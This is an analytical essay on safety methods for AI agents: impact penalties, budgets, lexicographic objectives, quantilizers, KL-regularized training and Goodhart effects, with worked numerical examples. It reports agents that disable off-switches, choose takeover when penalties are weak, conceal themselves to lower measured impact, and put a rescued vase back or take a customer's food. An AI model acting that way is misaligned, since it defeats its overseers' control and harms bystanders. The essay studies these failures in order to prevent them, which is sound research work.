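Designers can improve their chances by bounding the reward. If the agent is rewarded for the probability that one particular car is pink, the narrow task might be worth 0.999, and no plan can be worth more than 1. With penalties of 1 and 20 as before, any λ between about 0.00005 and 0.999 selects the narrow task. If the agent is instead rewarded for each pink car, takeover might be worth millions, and its penalty would have to be millions of times that of the narrow task for any λ to select the narrow task. So the penalty is most dependable when the agent can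 get nearly all of the possible reward without doing anything drastic.

The shape of the penalty also matters. The relative reachability penalty levels off as more vases break. In the room with a hundred vases, the penalty is 0.5β for breaking one and just under β for breaking all hundred. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every vase it smashes into mosaic pieces, but its owner wants the pieces of only one. Ignoring discounting, smashing one vase scores 1 − 0.5β, and smashing them all scores about 100 − β. With β = 10, these scores are −4 and 90. Each further vase brings the same reward but adds less to the penalty, so if smashing any number of vases scores above zero, smashing all of them scores highest. The agent therefore breaks all hundred vases if β is below about 100, and none if it is above.

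Even if every vase carried the same penalty and the same reward, the agent would still smash all of them or none. It would stop partway only if each further unit of impact added a larger penalty than the last, or if further work added less and less reward, as happens with a bounded reward.

Even if some range of λ selects the narrow task, that range can disappear when the impact measure counts effects that don't matter to people. A contributor to *best reasons for pessimism* expects that, in the real world, heat, air currents and the positions of air molecules would dominate an impact measure that takes no account of human values. In the example with takeover worth 10, suppose that acting at all adds a constant c to the penalty through such effects. This doesn't change the comparison between the narrow task and takeover, because c is added to both penalties. But the narrow task now beats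 doing nothing only if λ is below 1/(1 + c). Once c exceeds 10/9, that limit falls below 9/19 and no λ selects the narrow task. The contributor reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic, arguing that penalizing high-impact actions would mean penalizing low-impact ones too, which would make the system much less useful.

### Doing nothing or maximizing

Critics of impact penalties have turned this switch into a general objection. They ask for an agent that can put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, but they suspect that a penalized agent would do both if the penalty were weak and nothing if it were strong. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expresses a similar doubt in a newsletter passage quoted in *best reasons for pessimism*. He thinks it is hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and leave the AI useful, all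 at once. In his view, work on the subject had concentrated on the first two aims and had not yet dealt with how much less useful they make the AI.

The objection is correct whenever the penalty is proportional to the reward. If every plan's penalty is k times its reward, its score is (1 − λk) times its reward, so the agent chooses the plan with the largest reward when λ is below 1/k and does nothing when λ is above 1/k. Impact and success are closely tied when attainable utility preservation uses the agent's own reward as the auxiliary goal, which explains why critics first raised the strawberry case against that version.

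For other penalties, the objection is a prediction about the ratios r/p and R/P, and it can be wrong. Putting a strawberry on a plate is a bounded task, so taking over the world would add very little to the reward. Defenders can also distinguish output from capacity. The manager of a paint shop can ask for as many cars as possible this month and forbid the staff to enlarge the shop, and most people would understand the instruction. If the impact measure responded to capacity, a plan to paint ten cars with the existing equipment would get a small penalty, and a plan that also involved buying up every other paint shop would get a large one. It isn't obvious, though, whether repairing a spray gun, lengthening the shifts or switching to a better paint counts as enlarging the shop, and the formula has to be definite in every case.

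A convincing experiment would put all three options in one environment and show that some λ selects the modest one. The Options gridworld of Turner and colleagues comes close, since with a suitable λ the agent reaches the goal and leaves the crate free. But the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal wherever the crate ends up, so the harmful route's only advantage is that it is shorter. With the default discount factor of 0.996, saving two steps is worth less than 1 per cent of the reward. The other gridworlds also use a task reward of 1, and none of the gridworlds tests the case that worries the critics, in which the harmful plan earns many times more reward than the modest one.

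### Budgets and priority orderings

Instead of subtracting a multiple of the penalty from the reward, a designer could set a penalty budget and have the agent maximize reward among the plans that stay within it. With a budget of 5, the narrow task is allowed and takeover is not, so the agent does the narrow task. It does so however much reward takeover would bring, even at 30, where no value of λ would work.

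This is an advantage over a subtracted penalty if the agent might discover a catastrophic plan with an enormous reward. It also partly answers Krakovna and colleagues' complaint that constraints are too rigid. The constraint in their omelette example allowed no irreversible change at all, whereas a moderate budget would allow the agent to break a few eggs. But an agent with a budget has no reason to leave any of it unused. It would choose a plan with a reward of 1.01 and a penalty of 4.9 over the narrow task, doing almost five times the measured damage for 1 per cent more reward. The designers also have to know where to set the limit. Here any limit from 1 up to just under 20 would work, but they could know that only if they already knew the penalties of both plans.

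Constrained decision processes usually limit the expected penalty, which allows gambles that a limit on the actual penalty would forbid. A 25 per cent chance of takeover, with nothing otherwise, has an expected penalty of 0.25 × 20 = 5, so it fits the budget. Its expected reward is 2.5, which is more than the narrow task gives. A maximizer would do better still by attempting takeover with probability 4/19, about 21 per cent, and doing the narrow task the rest of the time. That uses the whole budget and has an expected reward of about 2.9. An agent that cannot randomize could look for a takeover plan with the right chance of failing. Designers could rule out such gambles by limiting the worst-case penalty, but that might forbid everything if nearly any action has a tiny chance of a huge effect.

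Another approach is to rank the objectives. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) give algorithms for an agent that maximizes a first reward, then maximizes a second among the policies that are best for the first, and so on. They prove that the algorithms converge to such policies, and use the algorithms to impose safety constraints. A lower-ranked objective has an effect only when several options tie for best on everything above it, so a strict ranking works badly in either order in the three-option example. The agent does nothing if low impact comes first, because only doing nothing has a penalty of 0, and it takes over if the task comes first.

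In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) builds an impact penalty into a ranking of this sort. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five objectives, in descending order of weight: deferring to a human, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The impact term extends attainable utility preservation to an agent that can't observe the whole state of the world and must rely on its beliefs about it.

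Although Nayebi calls the ordering lexicographic, the agent maximizes a single weighted sum:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

The weights are far enough apart that gains on lower-weighted terms cannot make up for a violation of a higher-weighted one. For impact and the task, this requires α₄ > (2B/c)·α₅, where B is the largest absolute value the task utility can take and c is the smallest positive penalty. The task utility can vary by at most 2B, so even the smallest positive penalty then lowers the total by more than the task utility could raise it. In the notation used for the penalties, the condition is λ > 2B/c. If B is 1 and c is 0.01, λ must be above 200.

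The agent in the three-option example would do nothing with a λ this large. Nayebi's agent can do more because its game always lets it propose an action and wait for a human to approve it or switch the agent off. Nayebi proves that in a single round, under every optimal policy, the agent waits, tells the truth, incurs zero impact penalty and pursues the task only within those limits. For the impact term, the proof compares each policy with an alternative that incurs no penalty, so it assumes such an alternative exists. A job that unavoidably uses up paint would not meet this assumption if any auxiliary goal depended on paint.

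Over several rounds, the weights must also outweigh everything that might follow from a choice. Nayebi finds that larger weights can achieve this only if the discount factor γ is below 1/2, and for the impact term below 1/3 at best. With a higher γ, designers would have to cap the rewards as well. A reward three steps away counts for 1/27 of its value when γ is 1/3, but for almost 99 per cent when γ is 0.996, as in the experiments of Turner and colleagues.

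Nayebi opens by proving that no agent that maximizes a single stream of reward can meet all the standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment with a shutdown action, a way to tamper with the reward, and catastrophes that the reward function scores as good. Separate objectives are meant to avoid this result, but they are added into a single sum, which the agent maximizes. Because the agent still chooses by maximizing, any protection comes from what the terms measure and from the rules of the game.

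Agents built with the other methods also maximize. An agent with an impact budget maximizes over a smaller set of plans, and an agent with a strict ranking of objectives maximizes them in order.

### Choosing λ in practice

Turner and colleagues tested a range of penalty strengths (λ) on an agent that learns without a model of its environment. In the Options gridworld, side effects began to appear at small values of λ, as the theory predicts. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished a level by reaching the goal, even though the gridworlds differed and the auxiliary goals were random.

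The threshold is the same everywhere because of the scaling term. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent cannot achieve any auxiliary goal, so every auxiliary Q-value drops to zero. The penalty is therefore the agent's whole ability to achieve those goals if it does nothing, which is also the definition of the scaling term. Penalty divided by scale is exactly 1, and the reward for finishing is 1 − λ. This is 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67, but at λ = 1.1 it would be −0.1, and staying put, which incurs no penalty, would be better. The narrow task in the three-option example has the same reward and penalty. An agent that finished the level without disturbing anything would still lose λ, so the threshold reflects how the measure treats the end of an episode, and we can infer little about damage from it.

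The Correction gridworld produced the pattern that critics predict. The agent will be switched off within two steps unless it disables the off-switch, and it can reach the goal only by disabling it. The model-free agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that strength it does not finish any level. At lower strengths it disabled the switch and went on to the goal. It compares acting with only one step of inaction, when shutdown has not yet happened, so its penalty for disabling the switch is far too small. An agent that could plan ahead with a model simulated several steps of inaction, which included the shutdown, and so gave disabling the switch a large penalty. It accepted shutdown at the default λ of 0.67, which shows that better measurement worked without the stronger penalty that made the model-free agent idle. This level can't show that the agent can do its task safely,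 because no safe way to do it exists there.

Turner and colleagues tentatively suggest a deployment procedure based on their results in Options. Designers can start with a high λ, at which the agent does little or nothing, and lower it until the agent becomes effective. This reduces the risk of releasing an agent that isn't cautious enough.

In the three-option example with takeover worth 10, the procedure works if the steps are small. The top of the good range is 19/9, or about 2.1, times the bottom, so a designer who halves λ each time will land inside it. A designer who cuts λ to a third each time could go from 1.2 to 0.4, and the agent would switch from doing nothing to taking over in one step. A bounded reward makes the range much wider. Suppose no plan can earn more than 1, the narrow task earns 0.5, and every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the narrow task's penalty. Then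 the top of the range is at least nine times the bottom.

When takeover is worth 30, the procedure fails however small the steps are. The agent does nothing until λ falls below 1.5, and its first action is then to take over. Designers watching an idle agent can't tell which of the two cases they are in. Before they start, they need some reason to believe that the agent will choose a useful plan before a catastrophic one, and that reason has to concern the penalties of plans they have never seen it carry out.

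A value of λ that works today may also stop working, because the range of values that work depends on which plans are available to the agent. An agent that learns more or gets better tools may find a takeover worth 30 where the best one used to be worth 10. In a gridworld, the experimenters could reset the level and try another λ.

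## What limiting the optimization itself would mean

An agent with an impact penalty still takes the plan with the highest score. To limit the optimization itself, designers would have to change how the agent uses scores to choose a plan. Taylor and colleagues describe such mild optimization only informally, as doing a job well enough without looking for the cleverest possible plan. They point out that many AI systems are mild only because they aren't capable of optimizing harder, and that this protection weakens as systems improve. They also knew of no attempt to directly penalize a measure of how hard a system is optimizing.

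Arbital also requires that the agent stay mild if it modifies itself or builds other agents, and that designers be able to set how mild it is.

### Goals that can be fully met

An agent with a modest goal can still have a reason to keep optimizing. If the painting agent's utility is 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, its expected utility is the probability that some car is pink, and each further car it paints raises that probability a little. If each paint job has an independent 0.001 chance of having failed unnoticed, one car gives 0.999, two give 0.999999, and no number of cars gives 1. More generally, Arbital says that if an agent can always get a slightly better prospect by using one more erg of energy, it has a reason to use up all the energy there is.

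An impact penalty does help here. Painting the second car adds less than 0.001 to the agent's score, so even a small penalty for painting it would outweigh the gain. However, the agent could still keep checking the first car.

Satisficing instead changes the decision rule, so that the agent accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, say 0.95. The agent may paint one car and stop, but it may also cover the galaxy in pink cars, since that plan's expected utility of 0.99999999 is above the threshold too. The outcome depends on which acceptable plan the agent finds first. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 per cent confidence. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and that plan would pass. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested satisficing for advanced AI, acknowledged this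 flaw.

A designer could add an upper limit. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the agent's expected total must fall inside a target set, and the agent uses separate safety criteria to choose among the policies that meet the target. If the target runs from 0.94 to 0.96, the galaxy plan no longer qualifies. But a policy of covering the galaxy 95 per cent of the time and otherwise doing nothing would meet the target in expectation, so the safety criteria have to exclude it.

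### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a more exact rule in 2015, which her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarized in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer needs a base distribution D over actions, a utility function U and a fraction q. D might give each action the probability that a person would take it. The agent ranks the actions by U, keeps the top ones that together have probability q under D, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to D. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, writes the probabilities as

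Q(a) = D(a)/q for actions above the cut-off, and 0 for actions below it

The action at the cut-off gets the remaining probability. With q = 1 the agent imitates D, and as q approaches 0 it comes to choose the best action that D ever produces.

Now let c(a) be a cost, never negative, that the designers left out of U. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D, so

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·c(a) = E_D[c]/q

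The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The designers don't need to know what the cost c is, as long as they believe that actions drawn from the base distribution rarely incur it.

Suppose a human painter has an expected cost of 0.001, because one plan in a thousand wrecks the paint shop, at a cost of 1. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.01. It reaches that limit if U ranks every wrecking plan near the top, because those plans then all fall in the top tenth and make up 1 per cent of it. In that case the quantilizer wrecks the shop one time in a hundred, while a maximizer would wreck it every time.

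Taylor also proved that no other rule does better in this setting. *When to use quantilization*, a later forum post, explains why by supposing that an adversary places the hidden cost, constrained only by its average under D. The adversary would put all of it on the action whose probability the agent had raised by the largest factor. If the agent makes that action t times as likely as D does, its worst-case cost is t times the average cost under D. Among rules that never multiply a probability by more than ten, the one that earns the most utility multiplies the probabilities of the top tenth of actions under D by ten and drops the rest.

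For a single decision, a program can get the same guarantee by drawing ten plans from D and taking the best, since this makes no plan more than ten times as likely as it is under D. Building the rule into a learned agent is harder. A contributor to a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

### Where the guarantee runs out

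The designers need a base distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1 per cent will probably do the task. Taylor and colleagues consider finding one the main difficulty. Suppose ordinary behaviour had a one-in-a-million chance of curing a certain disease. The inequality that limits harm also limits success, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would have at most a one-in-100,000 chance of finding the cure. To make success likely, the designers would have to set q to about one in a million. With a base cost of 0.001, the bound on expected cost would then be 1,000.

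Repeated use causes a different problem when harm requires a combination of steps. If each decision causes its own separate harm, the total for a hundred decisions is at most a hundred times the bound for one. But suppose a scheme takes six steps, and a person would take each with an independent probability of 0.1. The person would complete the scheme one time in a million, while a quantilizer that applies q = 0.1 to each step separately could complete it every time, if each step ranked at the top. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decision processes and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the policy, but it generalizes a version for repeated games that assumes the harms are independent. Designers could instead apply q once to whole plans, which restores the bound and restricts the agent to the kind of plan a person might have carried out from start to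 finish.

The proof also requires that c is never negative. If the designers overlooked benefits as well as costs, the average cost under D may be low only because large gains cancel out large losses. Carey extends the guarantee to hidden rewards with an upper limit. Suppose the hidden reward still averages −0.001 under D but can be as high as 1. The lower ninety per cent of actions might then each have a hidden reward of 1, and the top tenth would have to average −9.01. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would get −9.01, where the original assumption guaranteed −0.01. If hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee.

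Carey tested approximate quantilizers in three games, training them to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations. In each game, an ordinary reinforcement learner learned to score well on the flawed reward while playing badly, and the quantilizers beat it on the true reward. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat a plain imitator at making a simulated one-legged robot hop. But quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in a driving game and in video pinball, the only game of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied.

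Designers also have to choose q. *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?*, a forum post, argues that there is no principled way to do so, because true performance may collapse below some value of q that nobody can find without knowing the true goal. Choosing the penalty strength λ presents the same difficulty, but a mistake in q has a more gradual effect. In the three-option example, when takeover was worth 30, the agent switched from doing nothing to taking over as λ fell past 1.5. If a base distribution gives takeover a probability of one in a billion, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the agent's maximum probability of taking over from one in 100 million to one in 10 million.

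### Whether a mild agent stays mild

Nothing in a satisficer's decision rule stops it from rewriting itself as a maximizer, since a maximizer would very probably meet the threshold. Arbital calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because the agent approves of its present way of choosing but also approves of others. The change could be small, since at many points in its reasoning the agent could take the top-ranked option as easily as a random good one. It could also build a device or a second agent that maximizes for it.

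A quantilizer treats building a maximizer like any other action in its base distribution. If one person in 10,000 would build one, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most one time in 1,000, however highly U ranks that action. MIRI notes that maximizing is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize.

This protection depends on what people normally do. If one engineer in ten would hand the job to a powerful optimizer, and U ranks that plan first, the same quantilizer will choose it every time. Arbital concedes that a sufficiently intelligent person might build an AI to save effort. It suggests that, ideally, building a second agent would count as mild only if that agent is equally mild, but gives no formal definition that achieves this. As engineers delegate more work to AI agents, a base distribution drawn from their behaviour will contain more delegation, making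 a quantilizer more likely to delegate too.

### Why an impact penalty does not spread the choice

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation assign a number to each state or action. If the agent randomizes between two plans, its expected score is the average of their scores. This average can't exceed the higher score, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. In the three-option example with λ = 0.6, the narrow task scored 0.4 and doing nothing scored 0. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss has an expected score of 0.2, less than the narrow task alone.

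Penalizing unusual actions does not change this. *When to use quantilization* considers an agent whose score combines an action's utility with a penalty based on the logarithm of its probability under D. Each action has one fixed score, so the agent tends to take the same action every time. If people take that action one time in a thousand, the agent has made it a thousand times as likely, and the hidden cost could be a thousand times the base cost.

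Randomness alone does not provide protection either. The agent with a budget for expected impact did best by attempting takeover with probability 4/19, because that used the whole budget. A quantilizer's random choice is safer because it follows a distribution people have reason to trust.

### The KL penalty

The training of language models provides a harder case. Developers usually start from a base model that has learned to predict text. They then train it by reinforcement learning to produce outputs that earn more reward, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

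J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the base policy, r is the reward for an output, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y that the trained policy π produces. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as π makes outputs that are unlikely under π₀ more common.

In form this is like an impact penalty, but the policy that maximizes J is

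π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every output that the base model might produce keeps some probability, and better-rewarded outputs get more. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as an update of beliefs, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same solution whether the reward comes from human preferences or from automatic checks of correctness. At β = 0, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, only expected reward remains and the objective no longer refers to the base model.

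The reason for the difference appears when the KL term is split in two:

J(π) = E_π[ r + β · log π₀ ] + β · H(π)

The expectation includes a penalty on rare outputs, like the one in the forum post. Maximizing the expectation alone would lead the policy to a single best output. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its choices. Individual outputs have no entropy score fixed in advance, because the entropy depends on the probabilities the policy gives them. The argument from averages therefore fails, and a spread-out policy can score higher than any deterministic one.

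Whether a method subtracts a penalty or changes the selection rule is therefore partly a matter of description, because maximizing J over all policies and then sampling from the result is the same as applying a soft selection rule to the original reward. A more useful distinction is what the penalty measures. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation measure outcomes and still let the agent pick the best one, whereas a KL penalty measures the distribution of choices and limits how strongly the agent can favor the best choice.

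How much protection the softening gives depends on β and the reward gap. Suppose the base policy proposes takeover one time in a million and the narrow task otherwise, and takeover earns a reward of 10 while the task earns 1. The trained policy takes over about 0.8 per cent of the time at β = 1 and more than 98 per cent of the time at β = 0.5. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the general formula. If two outputs are equally likely under the base model, the trained model favours the better-rewarded one by a factor of exp(reward gap/β), so any error in the reward gap also enters the exponent.

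If the base policy would take over one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most one time in 100,000, whatever the reward. A KL-penalized policy has a comparable guarantee only if the reward is bounded. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no output becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely as under the base policy, so β = 0.43 gives a factor of about ten. If the reward is unbounded, the KL penalty restricts only an average across outputs. The quantilizer's divergence from the base policy is at most log 10, or about 2.3. A policy with the same divergence could raise the probability of a takeover from one in a million to about 20 per cent if it behaved like the base policy the rest of the time.

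### When the reward is wrong

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when this weakness matters. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper treats the reward as the true utility plus an error, and considers how often the base policy produces very large errors. If the error is heavy-tailed, so that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL penalty.

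Suppose the base policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². A reward above 1,000 then occurs one time in a million. If training raises that to one in a hundred, the average reward rises by about 20 and the divergence is only about 0.08. If training instead makes rewards above a million occur one time in 100,000, the gain is the same and the divergence is less than 0.0002. The rest of the time the trained policy behaves like the base policy, so the true utility hardly improves.

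If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and that utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues found the same difference between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors when they dropped the KL penalty and kept only the outputs whose reward exceeded a threshold. That procedure is quantilization, with q equal to the share of outputs that pass. With heavy-tailed errors, a quantilizer's true utility falls back to the base average as q shrinks. The 1/q bound limits how much harm a quantilizer does but doesn't guarantee any benefit.

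They examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. These networks supply the reward when developers train on human preferences. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring text and found an input so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would produce a divergence of about 13 and raise the reward by less than 0.03. But they think the errors are probably not independent of utility, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human preferences has worked.

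Other measures of divergence penalize rare extremes more than KL does. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that a penalty based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures related to KL, prevents unlimited growth in the reward for a broad class of tails. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) recommend the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio, whereas KL averages its logarithm. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 and the policy that raised the probability of a one-in-a-million plan to 20 per cent have equal KL divergences, but the quantilizer's chi-squared divergence is at most 9, while the other policy's is about 40,000.

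Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty compares. The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions at each step, and small differences can add up. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, the designers' reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures, which record the fraction of time each policy spends in each state taking each action.

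If the reward and the true reward have correlation ρ under the base policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( reward gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) )

with each gain in standard deviations. For ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the subtracted term is 0.6, so a policy that gains 0.9 on the flawed reward must gain at least 0.375 on the true one. The bound covers only policies that stay within what the base policy sometimes does.

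This penalty performed better in the experiments. The table shows the true reward (higher is better) for policies that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on a flawed reward.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
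| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which designers could not identify without the true reward. But chi-squared and occupancy penalties also tended to work over a wider range of strengths.

All of these methods assume a trustworthy base policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, examine the case where the base policy is a learned imitation of trusted people. An imitator trained on limited data may give a 1 per cent probability to an action that a person would never take. If an agent also takes that action 1 per cent of the time, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

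They prove that the problem gets worse in new situations, for an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. One such hypothesis is that people behave as observed until some unprecedented event, and then maximize the agent's reward. Past data fit this as well as the version without the switch, so the imitator gives it less weight only because of the length of the extra instructions. If those take 50 bits, the agent can wait for the event and then maximize reward with a total KL divergence of about 50 bits. An agent that diverges by only 0.01 bits per word would reach that total in 5,000 words. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

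Their remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. The agent in Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) also relies on help, but it is still a maximizer. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a large negative reward is possible. Once it has earned high rewards for a long time, untested schemes look too risky to try. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the value the agent predicts falls below a threshold. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average performance catches up with that of its best mentor, and that its own policy never triggers a simple type of event before a mentor has done so. Designers can therefore make a maximizer cautious without spreading its choices, if they can supply safe mentors and change what the agent expects.

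### A limit on training

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, propose limiting optimization at an earlier stage. They argue that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and model size are finite, and that the objective never fully captures what the developers want. Under strong optimization, either gap can cause a system that was improving to get worse, and nobody can locate the turning point in advance. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization, which could mean stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

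The case that some gap always remains is strong, but their claim that optimization will plausibly make things worse by default has less support. That claim relies on theorems about particular families of distributions, and they accept that nobody can know how heavy the tail of the real gap is. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they measured, which is some evidence against the claim, though from only two models.

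The proposal also lacks a way to set the limit. If the turning point can't be found in advance, nobody can tell whether a given stopping point comes before it. Maier and colleagues model stronger optimization by considering only the best-scoring fraction of the models that training might produce, which amounts to quantilizing over models. The 1/q bound would apply, but it is useful only if a typical model from that training process is safe, and they give no reason to think it is.

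Less training also does not necessarily make an agent milder. A network whose training ended early may still search for the highest-scoring plan each time it acts, while one trained much longer to imitate cautious people may not search at all.

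## How a maximizer presses on an imperfect penalty

An agent that maximizes a penalized reward searches as hard as it can for plans with a low measured impact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote Arbital's entry on mild optimization, thinks this pressure would tend to break the measure. Once the car is pink, the agent can still raise its score by lowering its measured impact in the twentieth decimal place, and it will consider very odd plans to do so. If the measure has even a subtle flaw, some of those plans will score well because of that flaw.

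An agent that searches more plans is much more likely to find one that exploits a flaw in the impact measure. Suppose that every plan gets the car painted, and that the best ordinary plan has a measured impact of 0.01. One plan in a million does enormous damage that the measure misses, so its measured impact is 0. An agent that compares a hundred random plans has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding such a plan. An agent that compares ten million will almost certainly find one, and will choose it to avoid a penalty of 0.01λ.

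Raising λ does not help, because it increases the agent's gain from exploiting the flaw. In the three-option example, takeover had a reward of 10 and a penalty of 20. If the agent finds a way to take over with a measured penalty of only 0.1, that plan scores 10 − 0.1λ, which beats the narrow task's 1 − λ at every λ. *Low impact* predicts that such plans will closely resemble the ones the designers wanted to stop. When a penalty rules out the agent's highest-scoring plan, the next highest is likely to be a similar plan that happens not to count as impact.

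Taylor and colleagues imagine an agent that spends every resource on keeping bystanders from noticing it, because hiding a little better lowers its measured impact a little more. A bystander who sees a machine repainting a car may stop to watch or phone the owner, and neither would have happened without the agent. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposed measures would reward concealment directly. It is based on how much data about the world, perhaps fifty years later, an ideal reasoner would need to work out whether the AI had ever run. An AI that changes little would do well on this measure, but so might one that destroys the evidence.

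Yudkowsky concludes that designers should want both low impact and mild optimization. He thinks they should try to build an impact measure that could withstand unlimited optimization, then assume it is flawed anyway and design the rest of the system to be safe despite the flaw. Taylor and colleagues likewise expect a mildly optimizing, low-impact superintelligence to be much easier to use safely than one that maximizes an objective literally.

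This argument applies only if the measure has a flaw. Researchers have found several, and some would cause trouble even without much search.

### Interference and offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues built two gridworlds to show the effects of a badly chosen baseline. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can take the dish off the belt on the way without losing time. In Vase, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent gets 50 for taking it off. The designers want the agent to then leave the vase alone for the rest of the 20-step episode.

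The agents used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate Q-value for each action in each state. Their rate of random exploration fell from 1 to 0 over the first 9,000 episodes, and they then ran for 1,000 more without exploring. For each combination of baseline and deviation measure, the experimenters tried eight penalty strengths from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best over the last 100 episodes. They measured performance with a score hidden from the agent, on which 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the harmful one, and averaged it over 20 random seeds.

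| | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, with relative reachability or attainable utility | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase, with discounted relative reachability | 0.98 | Performs well | 0 | Performs well |

In Sushi, once the customer has eaten the dish, the agent can never return to the starting state or reach any other state that contains the dish. With the starting-state baseline, this counts as impact, so the agent took the customer's food away. The agent loses no task reward by interfering in this way, so even a small penalty can be enough to make it do so. Since the experimenters kept the best of eight penalty strengths, a score of 0 means none of the eight avoided the problem.

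In Vase, the vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so the inaction baseline soon contains a broken vase. After the agent rescued the vase and collected its reward, it incurred a penalty at every step while the vase was whole, so it put the vase back on the belt. This offsetting appeared with discounted relative reachability because a state with a broken vase is a few steps further away when the vase is whole. Without discounting, the extra distance doesn't matter. The agent could still break the vase at any time, so a measure that counts only losses gave no penalty to offset. Every measure that also counted gains produced offsetting.

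The stepwise baseline removed both behaviours. In Sushi, the customer eats the dish if the agent does nothing, so the agent incurs a penalty for taking the dish but not for letting it pass. In Vase, the agent incurs a penalty when it takes the vase off the belt, and the baseline then compares its later actions with leaving the vase where it is. Putting the vase back would therefore add a second penalty instead of cancelling the first.

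The stepwise baseline still misses the coffee spilled on the winding road, because both simulated futures end in a crash. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "follow the road" as the baseline for this case, but see no easy way to define such a baseline without referring to the task.

### Penalties that stop making a difference

Unreachability, the simpler measure of how hard it is to return to the baseline, passed the Sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because it had stopped working. The agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty stays at its maximum of 1 and the agent behaves as if there were no penalty.

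*Low impact* describes how the same thing could happen on a large scale. If impact means the number of things an agent affects, every action has the maximum impact, because even a twitch of the thumb has a tiny gravitational effect on atoms across the galaxy. Measuring the size of each change does not solve the problem in a chaotic system such as the weather, where tiny differences soon grow into large ones. Any action will eventually move all the air molecules, so the agent incurs the full penalty for disturbing the weather whatever it does. The penalty then gives it no reason to avoid steering a hurricane towards a place where one would be useful.

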